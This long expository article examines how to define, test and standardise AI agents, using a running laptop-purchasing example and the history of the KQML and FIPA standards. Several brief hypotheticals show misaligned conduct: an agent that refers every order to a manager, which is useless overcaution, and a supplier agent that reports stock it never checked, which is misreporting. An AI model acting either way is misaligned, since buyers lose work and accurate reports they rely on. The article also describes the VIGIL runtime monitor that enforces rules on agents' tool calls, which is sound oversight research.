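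Orseau and colleagues ran their own version on a grid with four coloured balloons as the possible goals. Their devices react to which of six kinds of cell is in front and which of four directions the last move took, which gives 24 situations and 4²⁴, or nearly 300 trillion, possible rules. The scores below are negative logarithms of probability, so a lower score means a better explanation.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
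|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Changes target partway | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

Most of these results match intuition, and the agent explanation is still preferred when the route is almost twice as long as necessary. The fifth row depends on an extra assumption, that agents sometimes change their goals. Without it, the agent explanation scores 92.1 and the device explanation is preferred. The last row shows that the method can rank one explanation above the other even when neither is good. It gives a probability of 0.92 that the randomly moving object is a device, but a model that picks each direction with probability 1/4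 would score 138.6, better than either explanation.

Choosing the weights is harder when the method is extended beyond a toy grid. One option is to count every computer program as a possible device and give shorter programs more weight. But a program can contain an interpreter that runs agents, so describing any agent as a device adds at most a fixed length to the description. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising slow programs. This can favour agents too strongly, because the time an agent spends planning isn't penalised, and everything may start to look like an agent. They therefore suggest giving agents' goals less weight. They call the result a subjective probability that reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

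Later work scores systems on a scale instead of sorting them into two categories. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) models how systems at every level of competence would pursue a given goal. The score depends on how well the best of these models predicts the system's actual behaviour, so a system that pursues a goal badly can still count as pursuing it.

### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows that if an observer considers only what a system actually does, the comparison of devices and agents could classify a rock as an agent because it happens to be the right size to block a pipe and stop the water. The paper adds that the comparison reveals little about a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice, because the description of its behaviour is already too short for a goal to shorten it.

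"Discovering Agents" proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A company that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent under this definition, since it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

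Their main illustration is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and it ends up where it intended only 75 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that knows this will go left. The causal graph for the example has two layers:

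- **Within one run:** choice → position → cheese
- **Across many runs:** slipperiness of the ice → mouse's decision rule ← usual place of the cheese

An arrow means that one thing directly influences another. The arrows into the decision rule are the evidence of agency. An experimenter finds them by changing the ice or the cheese while holding everything else fixed. A second experiment separates goals from means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops responding to the ice, so position was only a means. The method labels the cheese the goal because the cheese affects nothing else in the diagram.

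The experiment for a thermostat is to replace the heater with a machine that cools the room when switched on. The thermostat still turns the machine on when the room is cold and makes it colder, so the thermostat is not an agent. Its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the new machine, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, where the training process is an agent but the fixed policy it produces generally is not.

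Systems built on language models complicate that last verdict, because a harness can add news of a change to the model's input. Suppose the supplier introduces a surcharge on orders of more than 30 laptops. If the purchasing agent reads the notice and places two orders of 20, it has adapted, although nobody has retrained the model. A script that always orders 40 would not adapt by itself, but the script and the employee who maintains it, considered as one system, probably would after a day or two.

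*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) has since based its definition of agency on this causal one. The experiments are demanding, though. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right agents, but only under five assumptions, one of which is that every agent responds optimally to every change. They also give cases in which it fails. In one, a human and a robot share exactly the same goal, and the procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent. It might also treat two purchasing agents as one if both minimise the same company's costs.

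The result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. In another of their examples, a designer draws a blueprint, someone builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer reads correctly or doesn't. If the model includes all three, the blueprint is the decision. Without the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, because a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. Kenton and colleagues accept both answers and describe the choice of variables as a frame for modelling the system.

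### Four choices behind any verdict

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend this point to agency as a whole. They start from four conditions for agency, based largely on a 2009 account by Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that nobody can apply any of the four without first making a separate choice:

- **Boundary:** an agent must be distinct from its surroundings. A person holding a stick can count as an agent with or without the stick. A learning system can include its whole neural network or only the last few layers.
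- **Source of action:** an agent must originate its own actions. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it does not, whereas a bird flapping its wings does. To identify the source, an observer needs a causal model, and the answer depends on the variables in it.
- **Goal:** every system fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a goal that values all outcomes equally fits any behaviour at all. Excluding such cases takes a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals.
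- **Adaptivity:** an agent must adjust what it does to what it observes. A thermostat's output changes with the temperature, which is adaptation in one sense. In another sense its rule never changes, since the same reading always produces the same output.

Abel and colleagues call a set of these four choices a reference frame, and conclude that any measurement of agency depends on the reference frame. They describe the argument as purely philosophical. They do not define a reference frame mathematically, and they leave a formal proof to future work.

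The argument supports a slightly weaker conclusion, that borderline cases such as the thermostat have no single answer. It claims only that two plausible causal models sometimes disagree about the source of action, and its claim about adaptivity covers "many" systems. This doesn't show that every system gets different answers in different frames, and it is hard to think of a sensible frame in which a healthy adult is not an agent. Abel and colleagues also call the choices arbitrary, which may be too strong. A train's speed depends on the frame of reference too, but two people who use the same frame will measure the same speed, and some frames are more useful than others. Abel and colleagues allow for something similar when they suggest that observers could choose a frame by how well it predicts or explains.

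### Looking for the boundary in the system itself

One reply is that an outside observer should not draw the boundary at all. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) argues that this leads to an infinite regress, because if an external agent must separate a system from its environment, something must first have separated that agent from its own environment, and so on. The paper instead locates agency in laws specific to the agent, which operate at a coarser level than the physics of its parts. The regress is a problem for explaining how agency arises, but it matters less to a standards committee, whose members can draw a boundary without explaining their own. The paper also focuses on how a system initiates actions and does not offer a way for the system to determine its own boundary.

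Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, had already tried to derive boundaries from the behaviour of a whole simulated world. He proposed defining an entity as a pattern in space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable, on the intuition that half a living organism is much rarer than a whole one. Soap bubbles also pass this test, so being an entity is not enough to make something an agent, and Biehl did not define the pursuit of goals. The measure also requires too much computation to apply to large systems without considerable approximation.

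A test could also examine what happens inside the system. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that behaviour alone is inadequate, because systems that act alike can work very differently inside, and a capable system can fail through bad luck, as the best poker player sometimes does. However, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, consider attempts to measure goal-directedness from behaviour and from a model's internal states, and conclude that neither can make the measurement objective.

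Abel and colleagues, who made the frame-dependence argument, also suggest a much simpler criterion in their plasticity paper. They define plasticity as the influence of a system's observations on its actions, and empowerment as the influence of its actions on its later observations. They speculate that a system is an agent if and only if both are greater than zero. The rock fails because its observations don't affect its actions. A thermostat in a draughty house would pass, because its temperature readings affect when it turns on the heating, and the heating affects its later readings.

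They also prove that a system's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and vice versa, so if the thermostat is an agent by this criterion, the house is too. Calling both sides agents is reasonable for a buyer and a supplier, since each is part of the other's environment and influences the other, but it is odd for a house. Whether a system meets the criterion also depends on its environment. In a fully deterministic environment, every system has zero plasticity because its own actions already determine its observations. Someone must also decide beforehand what counts as an action and what counts as an observation.

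Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, accept that agency can appear at several levels and provide a way to check a proposed boundary around an agent. They rule out trivial cases by requiring that an agent's behaviour differ between at least two settings of its surroundings. The boundary can enclose a whole group, which they treat as a single agent if doing so correctly predicts how the group responds to changes.

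The first example Jørgensen and colleagues give is actor-critic, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic component predicts the reward for each action, and the actor component picks the action with the highest prediction. The critic's only goal is accurate predictions and the actor's is high ones, so neither has the reward itself as its goal. Kenton and colleagues had found two agents in this design and suggested that a coarser model could show just one. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the coarser model is valid and that its single agent maximises the reward.

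Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, who vote on how much their country pollutes. They tested whether treating each country as one agent would predict the results when citizens' preferences changed. When the median vote decided, the prediction errors were 88.6 per cent smaller than with a baseline that ignored the changes. When one randomly chosen citizen decided, the errors were 9.3 per cent larger than with the baseline. So "the country wants less pollution" is a useful description under the first system but misleading under the second. The simulation is deliberately simple, and they present it as a proof of concept. It shows that the choice of frame can have measurable consequences, even if no frame is the only correct one.

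### What a standard would have to specify

A standards body can still write a test for agents, but the word "agent" is not enough, so the standard has to specify where the system ends and which test applies. In the surcharge example, the model alone cannot place an order. The model and its harness can adapt if the harness passes on the supplier's notice, and a fixed script can adapt only if the boundary includes the employee who maintains it. By moving the boundary, a vendor could truthfully give different answers about whether the same product is an agent.

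A causal test for purchasing systems might run as follows:

1. The system under test consists of the model, the harness, the tools and any stored memory. Staff may not alter it during the test.
2. The tester confirms that the system can do the necessary arithmetic.
3. The system places 50 test orders under the normal terms.
4. The tester changes the terms so that large orders cost more, and gives notice of this in a message that the system receives.
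5. The system places another 50 orders. It passes if it splits at most 5 of the first 50 and at least 45 of the second.

The second step is included because a system can fail for more than one reason. A purchasing system that cannot add up two invoices would fail the surcharge test even if it were trying to save money. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use its capabilities, and measures it relative to those capabilities. By that measure, most of the models it evaluated from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were not fully goal-directed, though all of them are now old.

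The tester would also have to choose the changes carefully. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that an agent coped well with changes to its environment that did not make the task harder. Harder tasks and irrelevant cues that looked like goals did affect it. A surcharge hidden in 30 pages of terms would therefore partly measure how well the system reads. A script whose programmer had foreseen surcharges would pass without adapting to anything new, so the tester should pick the change from a list the maker has not seen.

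Two laboratories that followed this procedure could reach the same verdict on a product even if they disagreed about whether a thermostat is an agent. The pass mark of 45 would still be a convention, like the three tool calls that the AI Agent Index requires.

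## Why is an agent harder to specify than ordinary software?

An interface specification lists the messages that a system accepts and the form of its replies. A behavioural specification covers what the system does with a message it has accepted. Engineers can write both for a lot of ordinary software. For example, an invoicing program accepts a quantity and a unit price as numbers, and for 40 laptops at 1,200 euros each it returns 48,000 euros. A tester can check this in a few seconds. Few companies have a complete behavioural specification for a larger program such as their word processor, but a fixed version of a program usually does the same thing when it gets the same input.

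An agent's interface is about as easy to specify as the invoicing program's. Version 1.0 of A2A names each operation a client can request, such as sending a message, checking on a task or cancelling it. Ghumare sets out how to write each operation in three technical formats, which the specification requires to be functionally equivalent. Mismatches tend to show up quickly. For example, version 1.0 renamed the task state "working" to "TASK_STATE_WORKING", so a program written only for the old name will not recognise the new one. The A2A project also publishes a kit for integration testing. However, an agent could format all its messages correctly and accept every valid order, yet never deliver a laptop.

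### Why the same order can turn out differently

Instructions to agents are often open-ended. "Buy 40 good laptops for the sales team" doesn't specify the screen size, the brand, or how long to haggle before accepting a price. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) says that a classical specification relates inputs to outputs, whereas an agent produces a sequence of actions and observations that ends in a decision. Many sequences would be acceptable, and nobody can list them all beforehand.

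More capable models don't necessarily solve this. In his review of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted, though this is one reviewer's impression rather than a measurement.

An agent's outputs can also vary under the same instructions. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text, and the software around it usually chooses among them partly at random. The purchasing agent might therefore accept a quote on one run and ask for a discount on the next.

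Memory adds another source of variation. If the agent stores a note on Wednesday that the supplier it used on Monday delivered late, it may take the same request to a different supplier on Friday. To repeat Monday's result, a tester has to restore the agent's memory as it was on Monday and submit the same request.

Finally, the supplier can replace the model behind its agent overnight. The agent's address, advertised skills and message format stay the same, so every interface test still passes. The new model may be better on average but handle some orders worse, perhaps by offering substitutes that the old one would have checked with the buyer first. The buyer gets no error message, whereas renaming a task state would produce one.

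### The same model in two harnesses

The same model can behave differently in different harnesses. The clearest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, whose rules and goal the player must discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for one model in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for all providers and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form the testers cannot read, and compacts long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The testers also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

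| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The effort setting changes the score by up to 45 percentage points in the Standard harness, but by about three in the other. Whether more reasoning is worth paying for therefore depends on the harness.

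The gap persists in newer models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with the adapter and 70.3 per cent without it. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 per cent with it and 49.8 per cent without. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2 per cent on the standard set-up. A buyer comparing only standard results would choose Fable, while one comparing only the best published score for each model might well choose Astra.

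OpenAI had already reported the effect in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes applying the same two changes, retained reasoning and compaction, to the earlier GPT-5.6. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but ARC Prize has since found a large effect in its own tests. The size of the effect probably depends on the task. These games reward remembering dozens of earlier moves, and the difference might be much smaller for a purchase that takes five steps.

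### How many runs are enough?

A demonstration in which an agent places one order correctly is weak evidence that it will place the next one correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions were grouped in families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly in one try, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and across the variants in a family. All five reached 100 per cent when one success in several tries was enough, so they did have the ability to answer the questions.

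These figures do not transfer directly to agents. Kelly and colleagues tested single questions without tools so that the results would reflect the model and not a harness. They also built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong. Of the remaining errors, 73 per cent involved visual perception, whereas an agent that orders laptops reads mostly text. But such an agent also takes many steps, and an early mistake can spoil the later ones unless the agent notices it.

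Any system that sometimes fails is less likely to get every run right as the number of runs grows. If the purchasing agent handles 97 per cent of orders correctly and its failures are independent, the probability that it gets 20 orders in a row right is 0.97²⁰, or about 54 per cent.

Testing for rare failures takes many runs. If an agent fails with probability *p*, it will pass *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent that fails on 1 per cent of orders would pass 100 tests in a row 37 per cent of the time, so 100 passes do not rule out a 1 per cent failure rate. Ruling it out with 95 per cent confidence takes 299 orders without a failure, the point at which 0.99ⁿ falls below 0.05. The test orders also have to resemble the real ones. If the supplier then changes the model or the harness, strictly speaking the tester has to start the count again.

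### Who controls which part of an agent

The company that deploys an agent often cannot prevent such changes, because it controls only some of the agent's parts. Staufer and colleagues' AI Agent Index traces who controls the model, the harness, the tools and the deployment of several products. OpenAI supplies both the model and the harness of its ChatGPT Agent and can see how people use it. Most other developers build on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. None of these companies has much control over the external tools and websites their agents use.

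Breeze, a product from the business software company HubSpot, is an example of divided control. Customers build Breeze agents by filling in templates instead of writing code. HubSpot's platform selects the model automatically and supports only OpenAI's models. The customer writes the instructions, chooses what triggers the agent and decides which actions need a person's approval. Breeze requires approval by default, but an agent that starts automatically, for instance when a record changes, can run without approval. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use of these agents, and its customers have no way to inspect the model. HubSpot has had the product tested for security weaknesses but does not publish the method or results.

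Suppose the laptop supplier built its sales agent on a platform of this kind. OpenAI could then change the agent's behaviour by updating the model, the platform's operator by changing the harness, and the supplier by rewriting the instructions. The buyer deals only with the supplier, which may learn of the first two changes only when customers complain. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents about the model alone may give buyers false assurance, because much of an agent's safety depends on its planning, tools and memory. Only four of the 30 products they examined came with a system card (a safety report published by the developer) that covered the agent itself.

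### What a useful description would contain

A test result can be reused only if the agent's description covers everything that could change the result. The evidence so far suggests that the description needs at least six items. The table compares these items with the fields of the Agent Card, the document in which an A2A agent advertises its skills, and with the information Staufer and colleagues collected.

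| Item | What the laptop buyer would want to know | A2A Agent Card | AI Agent Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which model, and when it last changed | No standard field | Models used |
| Harness | Its version, instructions and settings | No standard field | General architecture |
| Tools | Whether the agent can check the warehouse | Skills, not the tools behind them | Types of tool |
| Permissions | Whether it can make a binding offer | How callers authenticate | Which actions need approval |
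| Memory | What it stores about the buyer, and for how long | No standard field | Type of memory |
| Tested reliability | Failures per hundred orders, and on which orders | No standard field | Benchmark results for 9 of 30 products |

The gaps in the Agent Card are mostly deliberate, because A2A lets agents cooperate without revealing their internals. The supplier has a legitimate reason to withhold details, since a complete list of permissions would include the largest discount its agent may give, and the buyer's agent would ask for that discount. As a compromise, the supplier could show the full description to an independent tester and publish only the test results and an identifier that changes whenever any of the six items changes.

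The Index covers more, but it describes products rather than individual deployments. For platforms like Breeze, the team recorded the most capable agent a customer could readily set up, which may have little in common with the supplier's agent. The team also found no public information for 227 of its 1,350 entries.

Some parts of an agent, such as its tools, are hard to specify even for a willing developer. When ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in a harness that let it write and run code, the model built its own tools for each game, including a maze solver and a program that modelled the movements of patrols. A developer listing the model's tools in advance would have included code execution but none of these programs.

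### Behavioural contracts

Several research projects in 2026 have tried to specify behaviour without listing every correct action. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* proposes a contract with five parts, written *b* = (*C*, *I*, *A*, *V*, *G*). For the purchasing agent, they might look like this:

- **Context (*C*):** the agent has authority to spend up to 50,000 euros, and must consult the list of approved laptops.
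- **Input (*I*):** a request to buy 40 laptops.
- **Acceptable outcomes (*A*):** an order for approved laptops, a decision not to order with reasons, or a referral to a manager. Any of these satisfies the contract.
- **Verdict (*V*):** a procedure that grades the whole sequence of actions against the contract.
- **Limits (*G*):** the agent never exceeds the budget and never reveals it to a supplier. The company can keep these in a separate document with its own version number, and so raise the budget without rewriting the rest.

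This handles variation well, because two runs can take different routes and both pass. The difficulty is now in defining acceptable outcomes and judging whether a run achieved one. An agent that referred every order to a manager would satisfy the contract above but be useless, so the company has to define when a referral is justified. A person or another language model must then judge whether the agent had good reasons for not ordering, and a model's judgments can also vary from run to run.

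Limits are easier to enforce. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a monitor that checks rules against the full sequence of an agent's tool calls while the agent runs. A check on single requests can refuse a payment of 60,000 euros, but it cannot enforce a rule that depends on earlier events, such as one requiring a manager to approve an order before the agent sends it. VIGIL turns each decision into a query for a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. The design does not rely on the agent following the rules or on the text the agent reads being harmless. But these rules only exclude bad sequences, so an agent that does nothing breaks none of them.

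*Agent Contracts* (2026) adds limits on resources and time, with conservation laws for delegation. Applied to money, such a law would prevent the purchasing agent from giving two helper agents 30,000 euros each out of a budget of 50,000. The paper acknowledges that halting a model mid-run would need support from the model's provider, so control would again be divided between the provider and whoever runs the agent.

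For performance, as opposed to limits, a statistical promise is more realistic. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a framework called Agent Behavioral Contracts, which combines limits on how far behaviour may drift with statistical guarantees that the agent will satisfy its contract. The paper's own framework, AgentBound, instead enforces rules that the agent's owner has signed, and gives the same result every time. A company could sensibly use both, blocking any spending over the limit and measuring how often the agent fails to choose suitable laptops. These frameworks use different notations and cover different things, so a supplier that tested its agent under one could not easily show compliance with another.

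### The comparison with people and firms

A fair objection is that nobody can specify how a human purchasing manager will behave either. Her employer sets a spending limit and requires her to obtain three quotes, but doesn't try to predict what she will write to suppliers. Similarly, a supply contract fixes a delivery date and a penalty for missing it. Standards for people and firms mostly work this way, so perhaps a standard for agents needs no behavioural specification beyond duties and limits.

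The comparison holds for limits and even favours agents, because a harness can block a payment, whereas a manager with a company card can overspend and face the consequences afterwards. It also holds for duties to achieve an outcome. The supplier can promise 40 laptops by 1 March and pay if they are late, whether a clerk, a script or an agent took the order.

It is weaker where the rules for people depend on incentives and a track record. The manager may lose her job if she ignores the three-quote rule, but an agent has no job to lose, so the incentive has to fall on a firm. When three firms shape one agent, each can blame the others. A manager who has handled 299 orders well will probably handle the next one similarly, but if an agent's model changed last night, its past orders are a poorer guide to the next one. Agents may also be more likely than human clerks to make the same mistake at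 the same time. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all of the 30 products they studied rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models, so a single faulty update could affect many buyers and suppliers on the same morning.

A contract could partly address this by requiring the supplier to give notice before changing the model or the harness, as electronics manufacturers commonly do before changing a component. The supplier could keep that promise only if its platform and its model provider notified it first.

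## What did the first agent communication standards try, and why did they fade?

Agents were difficult to check from outside even before language models existed. In the 1990s two groups designed general-purpose languages for agents, and one tried to standardise the meaning of messages as well as their format. Both borrowed the idea of a speech act from the philosophy of language, where it means something a person does by speaking, such as promising, asking or ordering. Every message in these languages has a label for the act its sender is performing, because a message such as "1,200 euros each" could be an answer to a question, a firm offer or a complaint about the price.

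### KQML

The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) came out of a research programme sponsored by the US defence agency DARPA. *An Overview of KQML* (Finin, McKay and Fritzson, 1992) described it as a language and protocol for agents that share an application, such as transport planning. *KQML as an Agent Communication Language* (Finin, Fritzson and colleagues, 1994) set out its design and the first experiments.

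A KQML message wraps some content in a performative, a label for the speech act. In one example, an agent asks for the price of IBM shares. The performative is "ask-one", which requests a single answer, and the content is the query. Other fields give the recipient, the language of the content (a form of the programming language Prolog) and the ontology, a shared vocabulary that here covers stock prices. The software that delivers the message ignores the content, except to find where it begins and ends. Two agents can therefore use any language for the content, as long as both can interpret it and know the vocabulary.

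Finin and colleagues reserved about two dozen performatives. An agent could support just one or two of them, and a community of agents could add more if they agreed on what the new ones meant.

KQML also helped agents find suppliers through a facilitator, a special agent that kept a register of the services other agents advertised. A purchasing agent that knew no laptop suppliers could ask the facilitator to recommend one by name. It could also ask the facilitator to broker the question, which meant putting it to a supplier and passing on the reply. If it asked the facilitator to recruit a supplier, the supplier would reply directly to the purchasing agent.

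Finin and colleagues report that KQML linked planning, scheduling and database programs that nobody had designed to work together, and that it made integration easier. The systems were prototypes and demonstrations, mostly in military logistics and engineering design, and the programs in them worked toward shared goals.

### FIPA and the Contract Net

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) was a non-profit association of companies and universities, registered in Geneva. It issued its first call for proposals in October 1996, with a deadline in January, and planned to develop specifications during 1997 (FIPA, 1996). FIPA based its agent communication language on ARCOL, from France Télécom. ARCOL was part of a system called ARTIMIS, and the developers' *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals* says ARTIMIS was built for telephone and internet services "requiring cooperative interaction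 with human users". That origin helps explain some of the later trouble, because a telephone information service has little reason to mislead its callers.

The library of speech acts that FIPA (2002) adopted as a standard contains 22 of them, including "inform", "request", "propose" and "refuse". An agent has to support only one, "not-understood". In FIPA's notation, a supplier's quote for the laptops might look like this:

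```
(propose
  :sender (agent-identifier :name supplier-a)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name buyer))
  :content
    "((action (agent-identifier :name supplier-a)
        (deliver laptop 40))
      (= (any ?x (= (unit-price laptop) ?x)) 1200))"
  :ontology office-equipment
  :language fipa-sl
  :protocol fipa-contract-net
  :in-reply-to order17)
```

The first word is the speech act. The content, in a logical language called SL, describes the offered action and its condition, a unit price of 1,200. The ontology field refers to a vocabulary in which both agents can look up "laptop" and "unit-price". The message leaves the currency and whether the price includes tax unspecified unless that vocabulary specifies them.

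The protocol field places the quote within a longer exchange. The Contract Net is a procedure for awarding a task to one of several bidders. It dates from 1980, and FIPA (2001) listed its own version as experimental. For the laptops it would run as follows:

1. The purchasing agent sends a call for proposals ("cfp") to three suppliers' agents, asking for a price for 40 laptops by noon.
2. Supplier A's agent sends "propose" with a unit price of 1,200 euros, and supplier B's does the same with 1,240. Supplier C has no stock, so its agent sends "refuse".
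3. At noon the purchasing agent sends "accept-proposal" to supplier A and "reject-proposal" to supplier B, giving the price as the reason.
4. Supplier A delivers the laptops and its agent sends "inform" to report that the job is done. If something has gone wrong, it sends "failure" with an explanation.

JADE, a Java toolkit for building agents, has this sequence built in. According to the documentation of JADE's *ContractNetInitiator*, the buyer's programmer can also stop waiting and ignore any later bids.

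The procedure is simple enough for a short script to follow, which was partly the intention. In a second call for proposals, FIPA (1997) noted that fixed protocols let agents take part without a formal model of the language. But this simplicity leaves no step for a counter-offer, and if supplier A reports a failure, the purchasing agent has already turned supplier B down.

The language suited commerce less well than its choice of speech acts suggests. FIPA illustrates the call for proposals with a buyer who asks for 50 boxes of plums at a price below 10. A purchasing agent that followed this pattern would reveal its limit of 1,250 euros a laptop to every supplier. The formal definition of the call also covers only bids with one variable, such as the price, while a real laptop quote would have at least a price and a delivery date. FIPA mentions bids with several variables as a possibility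 but does not define them.

### What "inform" means

FIPA's main ambition was to give each speech act an exact meaning. It defined them in a logic of belief and intention. Suppose agent *i* informs agent *j* of some statement φ, for instance that supplier A has 40 laptops in stock. Writing B for "believes", the definition has two parts:

- **Precondition:** B*ᵢ*φ ∧ ¬B*ᵢ*(Bif*ⱼ*φ ∨ Uif*ⱼ*φ)
- **Expected effect:** B*ⱼ*φ

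In words, the sender believes that the laptops are in stock and does not believe that the receiver already has a view on this, whether firm (Bif) or tentative (Uif). The sender wants the receiver to believe it too, but the receiver need not, depending on how far it trusts the sender.

Most of the other acts reduce to "inform". When supplier A's agent proposes a price, it informs the purchasing agent that it will intend to deliver once the purchasing agent intends it to. When the purchasing agent accepts, it informs the supplier's agent that it intends the delivery to happen. The contract for 48,000 euros therefore consists of two reports about the agents' intentions, and the definitions don't oblige either agent to keep the intention it reported.

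The precondition rules out some ordinary business messages. At the end of a negotiation, a supplier might write "so that's 1,200 euros each" to avoid misunderstanding. Under FIPA's definition, the supplier's agent may not "inform" the buyer of the price, because it believes the buyer already knows it. The agent can't use "confirm" either, because that requires it to believe the buyer is uncertain.

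The precondition also requires sincerity. FIPA acknowledged in a footnote that an agent might sometimes not want to be sincere, for example to protect confidential information. It put such cases outside the scope of the specification, which therefore doesn't cover a fair amount of bargaining.

### The problem of testing beliefs

A communication standard is of limited use if nobody can tell which programs follow it. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, defined the problem as determining whether a program respects a language's defined meaning whenever it uses the language. Checking the format of messages is trivial, but to check the meaning of "inform", a tester has to show that the program believes what it sends. Wooldridge objected that nobody knew how to attribute beliefs in FIPA's sense to an arbitrary program.

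Supplier A's agent could work in two ways. One version looks up the warehouse records and reports 40 laptops in stock. The other tells everyone who asks that there are 40, without checking. When the warehouse does hold 40 laptops, both versions send the buyer the same true message. FIPA's definition would presumably permit the message from the first version and forbid it from the second, but the buyer cannot tell them apart. Reading the source code might not settle it either, because a program rarely has a part labelled "beliefs", and two engineers could disagree about which variable counts as a belief.

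An annex to FIPA's 2002 standard says that conformance testing "is not a problem which has been solved" and leaves it to future work. *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2011) traces the more general objection, that an agent's mental state cannot be observed, to a 1998 argument by Munindar Singh, one of the paper's nine authors. If he was right, and each firm builds its own agent, other firms would have only the maker's word that the agent complies with the standard.

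Wooldridge kept a mental term but tied it to the program's actual states by replacing belief with knowledge. Under his definition, an agent knows φ at a given moment if φ is true at every moment when the agent is at the same point in its program with the same contents in memory. Suppose supplier A's agent has a variable for the number of laptops in stock. If the variable reads 40 only when the warehouse holds 40, the agent knows the stock level and may report it. If staff sometimes remove laptops before they update the records, the variable sometimes reads 40 when the warehouse holds 30. The agent then never knows that there are 40, even when the figure is right, and reporting it breaks the rule.

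This makes the question a matter of mathematical proof, but the new rule is stricter than FIPA's because it requires an agent to know what it says is true, not just believe it. An honest mistake therefore becomes a violation. The proof also requires the programs of all the agents involved, and a supplier is unlikely to give its program to a customer. Wooldridge presented his language as a proof of concept, not a candidate standard.

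Later work automated part of the checking. *Model Checking for ACL Compliance Verification* (Huget and Wooldridge, 2004) applied model checking, in which software verifies that a system with a finite number of states meets a logical specification. It used a programming language in which agents have explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, which removes the doubt about what counts as a belief. A tester can therefore test definitions based on mental states, given access to the program and a language built for the purpose, but a buyer dealing with an unknown supplier has neither.

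### Defining messages by public commitments

The proposed repair was to define a message by what it commits the sender to in public. As Chopra and colleagues define it, a commitment has a debtor, who owes something, a creditor, to whom it is owed, a condition, and a result that the debtor must bring about if the condition is met. Supplier A's quote might create this one:

C(supplier A, buyer, 48,000 euros paid, 40 laptops delivered by 1 March)

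Once the buyer pays, supplier A is committed to delivering by 1 March. Delivery ends the commitment, and missing the deadline breaks it. The buyer can establish all this from the quote, the bank record and the delivery note, without knowing what supplier A's agent believed or whether it had beliefs at all.

| Message | Under FIPA's definitions | Under a commitment definition |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier proposes | Its agent will intend to deliver once the buyer intends it to | Supplier owes delivery if the buyer accepts and pays |
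| Buyer accepts | Its agent intends the supplier to deliver | Buyer owes payment on the agreed terms |
| Supplier reports delivery | Its agent believes that it has delivered | Supplier's debt ends only if the laptops have arrived |

Developers would be free to build agents however they liked, which suits firms that want to keep their software secret. All nine authors agreed that the meaning of messages in open systems must be based on social concepts such as commitment, and that FIPA's definitions are unsuitable for those systems. Their agreement is less striking because several of them had built their careers on research into commitments, but that doesn't weaken the argument about what outsiders can observe.

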